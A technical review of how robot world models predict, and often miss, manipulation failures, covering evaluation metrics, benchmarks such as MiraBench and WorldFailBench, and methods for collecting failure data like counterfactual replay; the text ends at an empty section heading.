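# Training robot world models on failure data to predict failures they have not seen

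## World models, robot failures and what counts as unseen

A robot world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen if a robot carries out a given series of actions. Engineers use these models to evaluate a robot's controller without running it on hardware, to choose between possible actions and to generate training data. All of these uses depend on the model correctly predicting whether actions will work. Most world models are trained mainly on recordings of robots succeeding, and they often predict success for actions that fail.

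A robot trying to pick up a cup closes its gripper a centimetre to one side, lifts, and leaves the cup on the table. Given the camera image from just before the grasp and the same actions, a world model may well predict that the cup rises with the gripper. *WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly this case as motivation. The motion looks very like a successful grasp, and training on successful grasps gives a model little information about what else can happen. *Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a grasp that is off by a centimetre may push the object, tilt it or let it slip.

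The obvious remedy is to train on failures as well. However, *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot training data, lists failure and recovery trajectories among the signals that remain scarce. No dataset will ever include every way a robot can miss a cup, either. Training on failures is therefore much more useful if the model can also predict failures that were absent from its training data.

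### What goes in and what comes out

The model predicts what will happen next from what the robot observes now and the actions it is about to perform. Zhao and colleagues write this as a probability distribution, $p(I_{1:H} \mid I_0, a_{0:H-1})$. Here $I_0$ is the current image, $a_{0:H-1}$ is a sequence of $H$ actions (in their case derived from the positions of the robot's hand and the state of its gripper), and $I_{1:H}$ are the next $H$ video frames. If $I_0$ stays fixed and the actions shift by a centimetre, the predicted frames should change from a lifted cup to a cup on the table. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) states the general requirement that a world model for robots capture the results of erroneous actions as well as successful trajectories.

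Ordinary training data do not force a world model to use the robot's action when predicting an outcome. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove that if the data contain only one action for each situation, then for any predictor that uses the action, there is another that ignores it and fits the recorded outcomes equally well. For example, if the robot in the recordings always grasped the cup properly, "gripper above cup" is enough to predict "cup lifted". The paper notes that the proof does not show that real networks ignore the action, since they may learn something useful from related situations.

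World models differ in what they output, and the output determines how anyone can check whether the model predicted a failure.

Ctrl-World, one of the models that Xu and colleagues test, generates video from several camera views, and a person can watch it to see whether the cup rises. To score such videos automatically, they check whether the predicted outcome is closer to a recording of a success or to one of a failure. This works in testing, but a robot at work has no recording of how its current attempt will end.

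A latent model predicts lists of numbers instead of images. An encoder compresses each camera image into a list, and a predictor computes the next list from the current one and the robot's actions. Researchers call the space of such lists a latent space. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds a failure detector on V-JEPA 2-AC, a latent model whose list has 1,408 numbers per frame. People can't interpret these numbers directly, so a second trained component has to determine success or failure from them. Liu and colleagues also warn that a small gap between finger and cup may barely change the numbers, even though it decides the outcome.

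Other models output a value, a single number that estimates success. Cosmos Policy, which Xu and colleagues also test, outputs actions, future images and a value. Xu and colleagues count a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success, but warn that it is not a calibrated probability. The outputs of one model can disagree. After Cosmos Policy was trained on failures, its value output still rated 12 of 49 failures with a tilted wrist as successes, while its predicted images looked closer to success in 40 of the same 49. A claim that a model "predicts the failure" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which output is meant.

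### Policies, rollouts and embodiments

A robot's policy, the controller that turns observations into actions, chooses what the robot does, so a world model need not. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the cup" and return robot actions. In the notation of the survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026), a policy outputs actions given the history and the task, while a world model takes actions as an input.

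VLAs usually output actions in short sequences called chunks. The policies that Liu and colleagues train produce 8 actions per chunk on one benchmark and 50 on another. The robot executes some or all of a chunk, then observes the scene again and plans its next actions. A world model can therefore check a chunk before the robot moves, but only as far ahead as it predicts. The simulated video tests by Xu and colleagues cover 16 frames, and they note that the prediction horizon limits which consequences of a failure can appear. If a cup slips from the robot's fingers on frame 30, a 16-frame prediction can correctly show the cup firmly held and still give no warning of the failure.

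A rollout is one execution of a policy from start to finish, on a robot, in a simulator or inside a world model. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, successful rollouts average 253 steps on LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and 8,557 steps on four household tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K. Each of their recordings has a single label, success or failure, with no information about when things went wrong.

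Embodiment means the robot's physical form: its arm, gripper, sensors and control interface. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an action is a list of 7 numbers for one arm and 23 for the R1Pro robot that does the household tasks. Ye and colleagues note that robots also differ in their control interfaces and in what the action numbers mean. A world model built for one robot may therefore be unable to accept another's commands unless they are translated.

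### Recognising, predicting and avoiding a failure

Predicting a failure is different from recognising or avoiding it. Suppose a robot's gripper is about to close beside a cup instead of around it. A model predicts the failure if it forecasts, before the gripper closes, that the cup will stay on the table. A system recognises the failure if it detects that the gripper has lifted without the cup. The robot avoids the failure if it shifts its gripper a centimetre before closing it.

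A single image is often not enough to recognize a failure. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an object resting on a table, which is normal before a grasp, a sign of a missed grasp after an attempted lift, and correct after the robot has put the object down. A detector therefore needs information about what the robot has been doing.

Published results tend not to separate recognizing a failure from predicting one. Zhang and colleagues define their task as predicting eventual failure from what is available before the next chunk runs, but their main ranking score uses the highest risk score from anywhere in the rollout, including steps after the failure has happened. A good result therefore shows that the detector separated failed rollouts from successful ones at some point, but not that it raised the alarm in time to intervene. Liu and colleagues report results separately for the 7.5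 seconds before an annotated failure and the time after it, which is more informative about prediction.

A robot can avoid a predicted failure only if something acts on the prediction. WorldGuide uses its world model during policy training to penalise actions whose predicted futures lie far from a successful one. Liu and colleagues then discard the model, so the finished robot gets no warnings. Sharper predictions also don't guarantee better behaviour. In a simulated kitchen, Xu and colleagues trained a model on replayed grasps, about half of them failures. After 5,000 steps, its values responded about four times as strongly to altered actions, but its success at opening a drawer fell from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. The same network also chooses the robot's actions, so training that changes its predictions can disturb its control.

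### Six grades of "unseen"

An "unseen" failure can mean very different things in different papers. Suppose a model has learned from many recordings of one robot arm reaching for one cup and missing it, and now correctly predicts that the cup stays where it is. The table lists six ways the next test could be new to this model.

| What is new | The cup example | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An instance of a known failure type | The gripper misses the same cup from another starting point | Little, if the model has learned that a gap at closing means the cup stays |
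| The object | The gripper misses a tall bottle | A finger that slides past a cup may knock a bottle over |
| The failure type | The gripper holds the cup well and opens too early | There is no gap at closing to go by |
| The task | The robot has to open a drawer | Success no longer involves anything rising from a table |
| The policy | Another controller misses the cup, tries again and gets it | A miss no longer means that the rollout fails |
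| The robot | An arm with a different gripper and control interface does the lifting | The same action numbers may produce a different motion |

The order is only rough, because a similar robot may well be easier for a model than an unfamiliar failure type, and a single test can be new in several respects. Each row removes something a model could have relied on to pass the earlier tests. A model that has learned "gap at closing, cup stays" passes the test in the top row perfectly, but its score doesn't show that it has learned nothing about premature release.

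The wording of a result can easily make the test cases sound more novel than they were. Xu and colleagues evaluate on 484 simulated failures held out of training. These are new instances of known types, because they come from the same six kinds of altered action, at the same severities, as the training failures. Only 53 start from demonstrations absent from the rest of the training data. Separate tests in the same work hold out whole failure types, with uneven results. Zhao and colleagues test on new objects, where the error in predicted object motion falls by 35.0% compared with the original model. The improvement holds for new objects, but the test measures how well the model predicts where points on the object move, not whether it classifies the outcome as a failure.

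In the policy row, the physics need not change. Zhang and colleagues describe a task in which the robot should pick up a toy lion and then a banana. Some policies miss the lion and never recover. Another may miss it, take the banana and come back for the lion. A detector trained on policies that never recover can mistake this detour for a failure. Zhang and colleagues also report results on a second real arm, a Franka, as cross-embodiment generalization. But they train the action-conditioned predictor from scratch for each benchmark, so the results show that the method works on two arms, but not whether a model trained on one would work on the other.

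### AUROC and false-positive rate

Most evidence on failure prediction comes as one of two numbers. Suppose a detector gives nine rollouts risk scores between 0 and 1. The four that failed score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five that succeeded score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random failure gets a higher risk score than a random success. The four failures and five successes form 20 pairs. The failures at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all five successes, the one at 0.6 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than three. The failure has the higher score in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every failure scores higher than every success.

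A robot that has to decide whether to stop also needs a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches three of the four failures and flags one of the five successes. The false-positive rate is the share of successful rollouts that the detector flags, here 20%. At a threshold of 0.25, the detector catches all four failures, but the false-positive rate rises to 40%. The AUROC stays at 0.85 because it depends only on the order of the scores.

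AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an alarm with a good AUROC can still be useless at a fixed threshold. If every score on a new robot were halved and then raised by 0.5, the order would not change and the AUROC would still be 0.85, but every rollout would score above a threshold of 0.5 and the false-positive rate would be 100%. Xu and colleagues found a milder case in simulated tests. On one set of tasks, their training on failures raised AUROC from 0.495, about chance, to 0.743, while the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold rose from 31.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues instead use conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from calibration examples to bound the false-positive rate.

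When failures are rare, even a modest false-positive rate can make most alarms false. If a robot succeeds in 950 of 1,000 rollouts, the detector above, with its threshold at 0.5, will catch about 38 of the 50 failures and raise 190 false alarms, so roughly five in six alarms will be wrong.

### When failures enter the training

Pre-training is a model's first broad training, and post-training is later training that starts from the resulting weights. Researchers more often add failures in post-training. Zhao and colleagues start from released models and continue training on 25,600 simulated interaction segments, nearly half of them from failed trajectories. They also cite four other recent projects that fine-tune on failures, including one by Xu and colleagues. That project adds 242 verified failures and 580 successful replays to the 2,000 official training records of a released model. The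 official records included 300 failed rollouts, so at least one released model had trained on failures before researchers added more.

WorldGuide is the exception, because Liu and colleagues start its world model from random weights and train it on successes and failures together. They use 2,000 of each for the LIBERO benchmark, and 140,000 successes and 17,000 failures for the SimplerEnv benchmark. They call this pre-training, and it does come first, but it is not very broad. The training data and settings are specific to each benchmark, and the model is fairly small, at half a billion parameters. The post-training results show how far added failures can shift a model that has already learned a great deal from other video, but they cannot show what the same model would have learned if its training had included failures from the start.

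## Checking whether a world model registers failure

Measuring how a model already handles failures is useful before adding them to its training data. The same extra data may not fix both a model whose predictions don't depend on the robot's commands and one that predicts the arm's motion correctly but gets the cup's motion wrong.

### Checks that need no recorded failures

The easiest check is to alter the actions and see whether the prediction changes. Xu and colleagues did this with a version of Cosmos Policy released for ALOHA, a two-armed robot. They edited the actions in 40 recorded episodes in three ways: freezing them, reversing their order and opening both grippers. The reported changes in the model's success value were all below 0.01. Nobody ran the edited actions on a robot, so their true outcomes are unknown. Still, a robot that doesn't move will rarely finish a task, so a useful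 success value should usually be low when the actions are frozen.

Another easy check is to compare the model with a forecast that nothing moves. Zhao and colleagues build this forecast by copying the first video frame 16 times. They track points on the object and the gripper, and measure how far each forecast places those points from their true positions in a simulator. The table gives the average error for the copied frames and five released models, before any training on failures.

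| Forecast | Object error | Gripper error |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first frame | 9.38 | 9.47 |
| Cosmos3 Edge | 8.40 | 7.42 |
| Cosmos3 Super | 8.63 | 6.32 |
| Cosmos3 Nano | 9.07 | 5.87 |
| DreamDojo | 9.57 | 9.54 |
| LingBot-VA | 9.60 | 9.63 |

The best model's object error is only 10.4% lower than the copy's, and two models' errors are higher. Cosmos3 Nano's gripper error is 38% lower than the copy's, but its object error is only 3% lower, and by the last frame its object error is slightly higher (14.65 against 14.42). It predicts roughly where the gripper will go, but its predictions of the object's position are little better than assuming that the object doesn't move. DreamDojo and LingBot-VA don't beat the copy on the gripper either, which suggests that they were barely following the commands in this set-up.

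However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of failures. Cosmos3 Nano's object error is 9.44 on clips related to failure and 8.67 on the rest, so most of the error also occurs when the robot succeeds. Some of the error may also come from unfamiliar simulated images, because the released models had not been trained on this dataset.

### Optimism and the value gap

A direct check for missed failures needs actions that someone has executed and seen fail. Suppose there are $N$ situations $x_i$, each with one action sequence $a_i^+$ that succeeded and another, $a_i^-$, that failed. Let $V(x, a)$ be the model's success value. Xu and colleagues define optimism as the share of verified failures with a value above a threshold $\tau$, which they set to 0.5:

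$$\text{optimism} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[V(x_i, a_i^-) > \tau\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The value gap is the mean difference between the values of successful and failing actions:

$$\Delta_{\text{SF}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[V(x_i, a_i^+) - V(x_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

Optimism can be misleading on its own. A model that gives every success 0.9 and every failure 0.6 has an optimism of 100%, but it separates the two perfectly, and raising the threshold to 0.75 would catch every failure. A model that gives everything 0.1 has an optimism of 0% but can't distinguish failures from successes at any threshold.

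The released Cosmos Policy model is close to useless for telling failures from successes on LIBERO-10, the long-task part of the LIBERO benchmark. Its optimism is only 2.51% (9 of 359 failures) because it gives low values to nearly everything on these tasks. At the same threshold, it flags 330 of 331 successful replays as failures, a false-positive rate of 99.7%. Its value gap is −0.001, and its AUROC is 0.479, slightly worse than guessing. Yet the same network, acting as the robot's policy, completes these tasks in 98.0% of 500 episodes.

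One plausible reason is how the values are defined. In training, the target value for a successful attempt shrinks by 1% for each step that remains. If a step is one robot action, the target is just under 0.5 at 69 steps before success and about 0.08 at 250 steps before. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would then classify most early moments of a long, successful task as failures.

On LIBERO-Goal, another part of the benchmark, the same model has an optimism of 79.13%. Its mean value is 0.603 for successful actions and 0.601 for failing ones. The optimism scores on the two sets of tasks differ widely, but on both sets the value is almost unrelated to the outcome. Reports of optimism should therefore include the value gap and the false-positive rate.

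Breaking the results down by failure type also helps. Across all of LIBERO-Goal, the released model's AUROC is 0.497, about chance. But when the arm overshoots the object, the AUROC is between 0.85 and 0.96, depending on the size of the overshoot (with only 6 to 10 failures at each size). When the wrist is tilted, the AUROC falls from 0.44 to 0.31 as the tilt grows, so the model becomes more likely to score failures above successes. An engineer who has time to collect only one kind of failure would do better to collect tilted-wrist failures.

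Video predictions need a similar check, but automatic scoring can exaggerate how often a model predicts success for actions that fail. Xu and colleagues tested a model trained only on successes in one real-arm scene, using 15 failing action sequences from that scene. Their distance measure classed 13 of the 15 predictions as successes. Three people who watched the same predictions, without knowing which model had made them, judged 8 successful by majority vote, which is still more than half.

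### Two propositions about training data

Xu and colleagues prove, in the first of two propositions, that a predictor can ignore the action and still fit data with one action per situation. Each training record has a situation $x_i$, an action $a_i$ and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The predictor outputs a logit $f(x, a)$, which the logistic function $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$ turns into a probability of success. The loss on a record is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome.

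In the first proposition, every action is $a_i = \pi(x_i)$, so we can define a predictor that ignores the action as $h(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$. It outputs the same number as $f$ on every record and therefore has the same loss.

The second proposition adds matched pairs, in which the same situation occurs once with an action that succeeded and once with an action that failed. A predictor that ignores the action must give both records the same logit $u$, so its loss on the pair is

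$$\log(1+e^{-u}) + \log(1+e^{u}).$$

The loss is smallest at $u = 0$, where the predictor gives each record a 50% chance of success and the loss is $2\log 2 \approx 1.386$. Predicting a higher chance of success for both records increases the loss. At $u = 2$, where that chance is 88%, the loss is about 2.25.

A predictor that uses the action can do better. If its logits for the two actions differ by $\Delta$, the lowest loss it can reach on the pair is

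$$2\log(1+e^{-\Delta/2}).$$

With $\Delta = 2$, the lowest possible loss is about 0.627. The predictor reaches this loss by giving the successful action a logit of 1 (a 73% chance of success) and the failing action a logit of −1 (27%). With $\Delta = 6$, the loss can fall to about 0.10.

How much this matters depends on how many pairs there are. If a dataset of $n$ records contains $m$ separate pairs, they add at least $(2m/n)\log 2$ to the average loss of any predictor that ignores the action. This minimum is about 0.14 for 100 pairs among 1,000 records, and zero if there are no pairs. This suggests checking the dataset as well as the model, by counting before training how often similar situations occur with different actions and opposite outcomes.

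The propositions support only limited conclusions about trained networks. They concern a simplified loss, whereas the released models are trained on other objectives, and they describe which predictors can fit the data, not which one training will find. The second proposition doesn't guarantee good predictions on new cases, since a network could fit every training pair and still be wrong about a new way of missing the cup. The propositions also don't show that failures from a policy's own attempts are useless, because a policy with some randomness can take different actions in the same situation. Matched pairs are an idealization on real hardware, since putting a cup back in the same place and replaying the first half of a demonstration doesn't guarantee that the robot will observe exactly the same thing.

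### Optimism in released models

World models other than Cosmos Policy are optimistic too. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 model configurations by keeping the starting image fixed and changing successful actions into ones that should fail, in six different ways. For a premature release, for example, it scales the left hand's commands to 2% of their original size between 40% and 80% of the way through the sequence. For a tilted wrist, it adds 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees) to the wrist joints.

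Each world model generates one video for the original actions and one for the altered actions. A vision-language model then compares the two videos at seven late frames and judges whether the object is in the same place and state. If its answer is "same" for at least four frames, the prediction counts as optimistic. Yang and colleagues report the share of predictions that are not optimistic, which they call failure preservation.

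The six configurations that take robot commands as input score between 12.8% and 48.7%, so by this measure they miss about 51% to 87% of the failures. The other six, which take text instructions describing the failure, are not world models in the sense used here.

Extra training on successful demonstrations seems to make world models worse at preserving failures. After post-training on data from the GR-1 humanoid robot, the smaller DreamDojo model completed 92% of ordinary tasks in its predicted videos, up from 14%, but its failure preservation fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. The larger model's failure preservation was 12.8% both before and after. Nearly all of the published scores are multiples of 1/39, so each probably comes from about 40 cases. The smaller model's drop would then be from about 19 preserved failures to 9.

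One reason to treat these numbers with caution is that the judge compares a model's prediction for altered actions with its prediction for the original actions, which may not show a success. Before post-training, the larger DreamDojo model completed only 18% of ordinary tasks in its predictions, yet about 87% of its predictions for altered actions counted as optimistic. Many of these were probably not false successes. The model may have produced much the same unsuccessful video for both sets of actions, which would show that it ignored the change but not that it predicted success.

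The second is that Yang and colleagues assume the altered actions fail. They write that under correct physics each change "necessarily prevents task completion", but they did not execute the altered actions to check. Xu and colleagues executed actions with the same six kinds of change on LIBERO-Goal, and 1,196 of 1,680 attempts still succeeded. Even with premature release at the highest severity, 16 of 56 attempts succeeded. The robot, tasks and severities differ, so these figures don't give an error rate for MiraBench, but some of the predictions it counts as optimistic may well be correct.

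### Replaying real executions

The surest way to avoid this problem is to let a real robot produce the outcome first. In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded 335 episodes of robots and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. They gave a world model the first image and the recorded actions, then compared the video it generated with what happened. In the 275 episodes under human control, which lasted about two minutes each, around 40% of the attempts failed.

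A vision-language model checks the predicted final image of each attempt against statements that are true of the real one, such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper". A separate score measures how closely the arm and the objects follow their real positions throughout the video. Human raters who compared pairs of predictions agreed with the benchmark's scores in 88.1% to 93.2% of cases.

A model's position and outcome scores can differ widely. On full episodes with the AgiBot G2 robot, the best model, GE-Sim 2.0, scores 73.5 out of 100 for position but 60.3 for outcomes. The other four models score between 33 and 42 for outcomes. In one example, the predicted motion scores 80.8 for position but zero for outcome, because the prediction leaves open a drawer that the real robot closed.

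Scoring the arm and the object separately gives results that agree with the comparison with a copied first frame. In the first 30 seconds of the AgiBot episodes, Cosmos 3 scores 89.4 for the position of the arm and 45.4 for the object. IRASim, another video model, scores 78.8 and 29.1. Every model in the benchmark scores higher on the arm than on the object for every robot, and the same pattern holds for human hands. This is stronger evidence than the simulated comparison because the objects moved in the real world and the models had already adapted to the AgiBot robot.

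That adaptation used 1,779 episodes in which about 20% of the attempts were failed or suboptimal, so a moderate share of failures in the training data did not fix the problem. But the models were not compared with ones adapted only to successes, so we can't tell from these scores whether the failures helped. The outcome score also pools successful and failed attempts, so it doesn't measure optimism. A wrong outcome late in a two-minute video may be due to accumulated errors. GE-Sim 2.0 scores 72.5 for outcomes over the first 30 seconds, well above its score for full episodes.

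### Good rankings and wrong explanations

Engineers often want to know which of several policies is best, and a world model might seem good enough for that if it ranks them correctly by success rate. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a model also gets the failures right. They ran policies in a reference environment and inside seven world models. Inside a world model, the policy chooses each action based on the frames the model has generated so far. On RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, they used 20 tasks and five policies, with 50 reference rollouts for each pair of task and policy.

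The first test compares the reasons for failure in the world model and the simulator. Two experts labelled each failure as a planning failure, such as going for the wrong object, or an execution failure, such as reaching for the right object and dropping it. Suppose a policy has 10% planning failures and 30% execution failures in the simulator, but 30% and 10% in the world model. The success rate is 60% in both, but each type of failure is off by 20 percentage points. On RoboTwin, the seven models' average errors range from 15.9 to 33.5 points. Rerunning the same policies in the simulator gave an average error of 6.1 points, so chance explains only a small part of the models' errors.

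The second test concerns the stage at which a policy fails. DW05, the model that best tracks success rates, has a correlation of 0.597 with the simulator on success rates across policies, but only 0.052 on how often each policy fails at each stage. Repeated runs in the simulator correlate at 0.942 and 0.903, so the stages of failure are reproducible. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of simulator rollouts and while placing it in 16%. Inside DreamDojo, the same policy failed at the grasp in 6% of rollouts and at placement in 46%.

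A world model can rank policies well and still make these errors because a success rate doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. Suppose policy A drops the cup in 20% of attempts and policy B in 50%. A model that never predicts a drop, but predicts that A will misplace the cup in 20% of attempts and B in 50%, will still rank them correctly. An engineer who trusted the model would work on placement, although both policies need a better grip.

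Closed-loop use can easily produce this kind of swap. If the gripper misses the cup but the model generates frames showing the cup in the gripper, the policy will continue as if the grasp had succeeded. When something goes wrong later, as it often does in a long generated video, the rollout still counts as a failure, but at the wrong stage. The benchmark doesn't isolate this mechanism, but it would explain why failures shift from grasping to placement in DreamDojo with all five policies.

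Even the rankings are unreliable. DW05's correlation of 0.597 is the highest of the seven models, the next highest is 0.260, and two are negative. Each correlation is based on only five policies, three of which are the same policy trained on different amounts of data. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports that some world models, when they generate video with only two sampling steps, rank the robot policy Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA does better on a real robot.

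The third test in WorldFailBench checks whether a world model reproduces the point at which a policy stops working. Zhang, Tang and colleagues moved, rotated or resized objects in small steps until they found neighbouring conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They fixed a set of 60 such pairs on RoboTwin, measured the simulator's success rates again with new random seeds, and ran each policy ten times per condition in every world model. In 400 of the 420 comparisons (95.2%), the world model understated the change in success rate.

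In the clearest example, a policy that adjusts a bottle succeeded every time with the bottle at −60 degrees and never at −80 degrees. Two world models predicted a drop of 20 points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement. No prediction can overstate a drop from 100% to zero, so cases like this one raise the share of understatements. The test also includes only pairs with a large change in the simulator, so it can't show how often a model predicts a sudden drop where there is none. But repeated simulator runs reproduced the changes to within 2 points on average, while the models' average errors were between 46 and 72 points. A policy that looks robust in one of these models may therefore fail every time after a small rotation of the object.

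## Collecting failures and verifying their labels

To learn that a badly aimed grasp leaves a cup on the table, a world model needs recordings of such failures, with images from before and after the grasp and the robot's actions in between. These recordings are scarce partly because researchers don't always keep them. In their survey of robot training data, Ye and colleagues note that researchers often discard failed and near-failed attempts or label them only coarsely.

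Researchers can get more failure data in several ways. A person can steer a robot into a failure, a policy can run until it fails, a program can insert errors in a simulator, a robot can replay a successful demonstration with altered actions, or a video model can generate the failure. These sources differ in cost, realism, which failures they cover and how reliable their labels are.

### Staged, spontaneous and simulated failures

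In staged teleoperation, a person controls a real robot and makes it fail. The recordings capture real physics, and the operator can choose the mistake, so rare failures are as easy to collect as common ones. The main requirement is human time, since someone has to drive the robot, reset the scene and annotate the recording. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents ViFailback, a dataset of 4,545 failed and 657 successful attempts at 100 tasks on a real ALOHA robot. People teleoperated 4,995 of the 5,202 attempts. Most of the failures were presumably deliberate, since there are about seven for every success. A person who misses a cup on purpose may not miss it the way a policy does, and may stop where a policy would carry on with an empty gripper.

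Policy rollouts avoid this problem because the failures come from the controller that engineers want to monitor. However, a good policy rarely fails. Xu and colleagues ran the released Cosmos Policy model for 8,000 simulated episodes on LIBERO-Goal and obtained 238 failures, about one in 34 episodes. Two of the ten tasks accounted for 61.8% of them, and one task produced none. On hardware, someone would have had to reset the scene after every episode. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes collecting failures this way as time-consuming and unsafe. The labels also tend to be coarse. All 238 failures ran to the limit of 300 steps, so the outcome alone doesn't show when each episode went wrong.

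A simulator makes failures easy to produce and label precisely. *RoboFAC* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) starts from scripted motions that complete a task and replaces one stage with faulty code. For a position error, the program moves the gripper's target from $p$ to $p + \delta p$. Because the program sets the error and its stage, nobody has to identify them from the video. But this method can only produce errors that someone thought to program.

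Pacaud and colleagues checked whether their programmed errors resemble natural ones. They ran a policy on 92 simulated tasks, labelled three failures per task by hand and found a similar mix of failure types. This supports their choice of errors, at least for that policy, but doesn't show that the simulator is realistic. In a separate test, they fine-tuned a vision-language model to judge success and failure. Training it only on simulated examples changed its accuracy little on two real-world benchmarks (0.65 to 0.69 and 0.73 to 0.72) and lowered it on a third (0.75 to 0.66). Adding examples based on real images raised accuracy on the same benchmarks to 0.78, 0.83 and 0.85. The second training set was also larger, so the real images may not explain the whole improvement.

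### Four datasets built for judging failures

The table compares ViFailback and RoboFAC with two other datasets, GuardianFail-36k (Pacaud and colleagues) and AHA (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, ICLR 2025). RLBench is a robot simulator, and BridgeDataV2 is a collection of real-robot recordings.

| Dataset | Robot | Tasks | Failures | Annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViFailback | Real ALOHA, two arms | 100 | 4,545 | Moment, subtask, type and reason; corrections in words and drawn symbols |
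| RoboFAC | Simulated arms; real SO-100 arm | 14 simulated, 6 real | 8,960 simulated, 480 real | Stage, type and explanation; corrections in words |
| GuardianFail-36k | Simulated arm (RLBench); real-robot images (BridgeDataV2) | 52 simulated, plus BridgeDataV2 episodes | About half of 36,876 examples | Success or failure, with step-by-step reasoning |
| AHA | Simulated arm (RLBench) | RLBench tasks | Dataset not released | Seven failure types, with explanations in words |

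All four mainly train vision-language models to judge failures, not world models to predict them. ViFailback, for example, turns its recordings into 58,128 questions and answers, such as whether the task succeeded and in which subtask the failure began. A world model has stricter data requirements than such a judge, because it needs the actions and their true consequences rather than images and correct descriptions.

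The real-robot part of GuardianFail-36k shows most clearly how data for training a judge differs from data for training a world model, because no robot failed in it. Pacaud and colleagues took successful recordings and either changed the instruction so that it no longer matched the video or replaced the final image with the first one. If the instruction is "close the drawer" and the robot opens it, a judge can learn from the mismatch, but the video gives a world model only an ordinary example of a drawer opening. The swapped image would harm a world model because, paired with the original actions, it would teach the model that a good grasp leaves the cup on the table.

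ViFailback is more promising for world models because its recordings include the measured motion of the robot's joints. Zeng and colleagues use the videos but leave the information in the failed actions to future work. Other datasets are built for world models, such as the simulated interaction segments that Zhao and colleagues use for post-training.

The datasets also categorize failures differently. ViFailback has four types: a wrong plan, a gripper in the wrong position or orientation, a gripper that opens or closes wrongly, and human interference. RoboFAC has six: a skipped step, the wrong object, a wrong position, a wrong orientation, a poor grasp, and bad timing. Dropping a cup too early counts as a gripper opening wrongly in ViFailback, but would probably count as bad timing in RoboFAC. A claim that a model predicts an "unseen failure type" therefore depends partly on how the dataset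 defines its types.

People do most of the quality control by looking at recordings. For ViFailback, annotators mark the moment of failure and draw the correction on the image, a vision-language model writes the explanation, and people check it. For RoboFAC, Ye and colleagues discard simulated trajectories with unexpected collisions or sudden jumps in joint position, and people then rate every sample. On the 10% of samples that two people rated, their agreement was 0.86 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

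### Replaying a demonstration with altered actions

Counterfactual replay produces failures that differ from a success only after a known moment. Xu and colleagues used their version, CureWM, on LIBERO-Goal.

Xu and colleagues start with a successful demonstration and replay it unchanged. Even in a simulator, some of these replays fail. Of the 90 demonstrations they replayed to build the training and test sets, they dropped the 7 that failed, then used 27 of the remaining 83 for training and 56 for testing.

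Next, they divide the demonstration into approach, grasp, carry and place, and choose a moment $t_f$ at which to intervene. The moment depends on the type of error, since a robot can't drop a cup that it hasn't picked up. Up to that moment, the altered actions $a'_t$ are the same as the original actions $a_t$:

$$a'_t = a_t \quad \text{for } t < t_f.$$

They apply one of six alterations from $t_f$ onwards: overshooting the object, letting it slip while carrying it, oscillating at contact, gripping too weakly, releasing too early or tilting the wrist. Each alteration comes in five severities, which gives 27 × 6 × 5 = 810 altered replays for the training set.

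They then execute every replay and record the images, actions and outcome, because the outcomes are hard to guess. In the test set, a weakened grip caused no failures in 56 attempts at severity 0.4, but 40 failures at severity 0.6. Failures from wrist tilt increased more gradually, from 12 to 23, 31 and 35 as the severity rose from 0.4 to 1.0.

A type of alteration enters the training data only if its failure rate never falls as severity rises. This is a reasonable check that the severity scale is meaningful, but chance variation can break the rule when failures are few. The test set has 7, 6, 10 and 8 overshoot failures at successive severity levels, which would break it.

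Finally, Xu and colleagues keep both the failed and the successful replays. Of the 810 training replays, 242 failed and 568 succeeded. Twelve of the successes appear twice in the training data, making 580 success records. A failed replay gets a target value of zero, while a successful one keeps its usual target. A model that generates video learns from the recorded frames instead. Xu and colleagues add these replays to the original training data and fine-tune the whole network with its original objective. They don't give the model any information about which successes and failures came from the same demonstration.

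About one in three altered replays failed, compared with one in 34 policy rollouts, so altered replays needed far fewer runs to produce each failure. The method requires a scene that can be reset accurately and a reliable way to check the outcome. Like simulator perturbation, it is also limited by the need to decide in advance which errors to try.

Keeping the successful replays should help a model learn where an error becomes serious. Without them, it could learn that any unusual movement fails. Xu and colleagues trained two models without the successful replays. These models had optimism of 43.4% and 49.0% on the test failures, compared with 30.2% to 43.0% for four models trained on the full data. The successful replays seem to help, although the closest two results differ by only 0.4 percentage points.

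### What the replays changed on LIBERO-Goal

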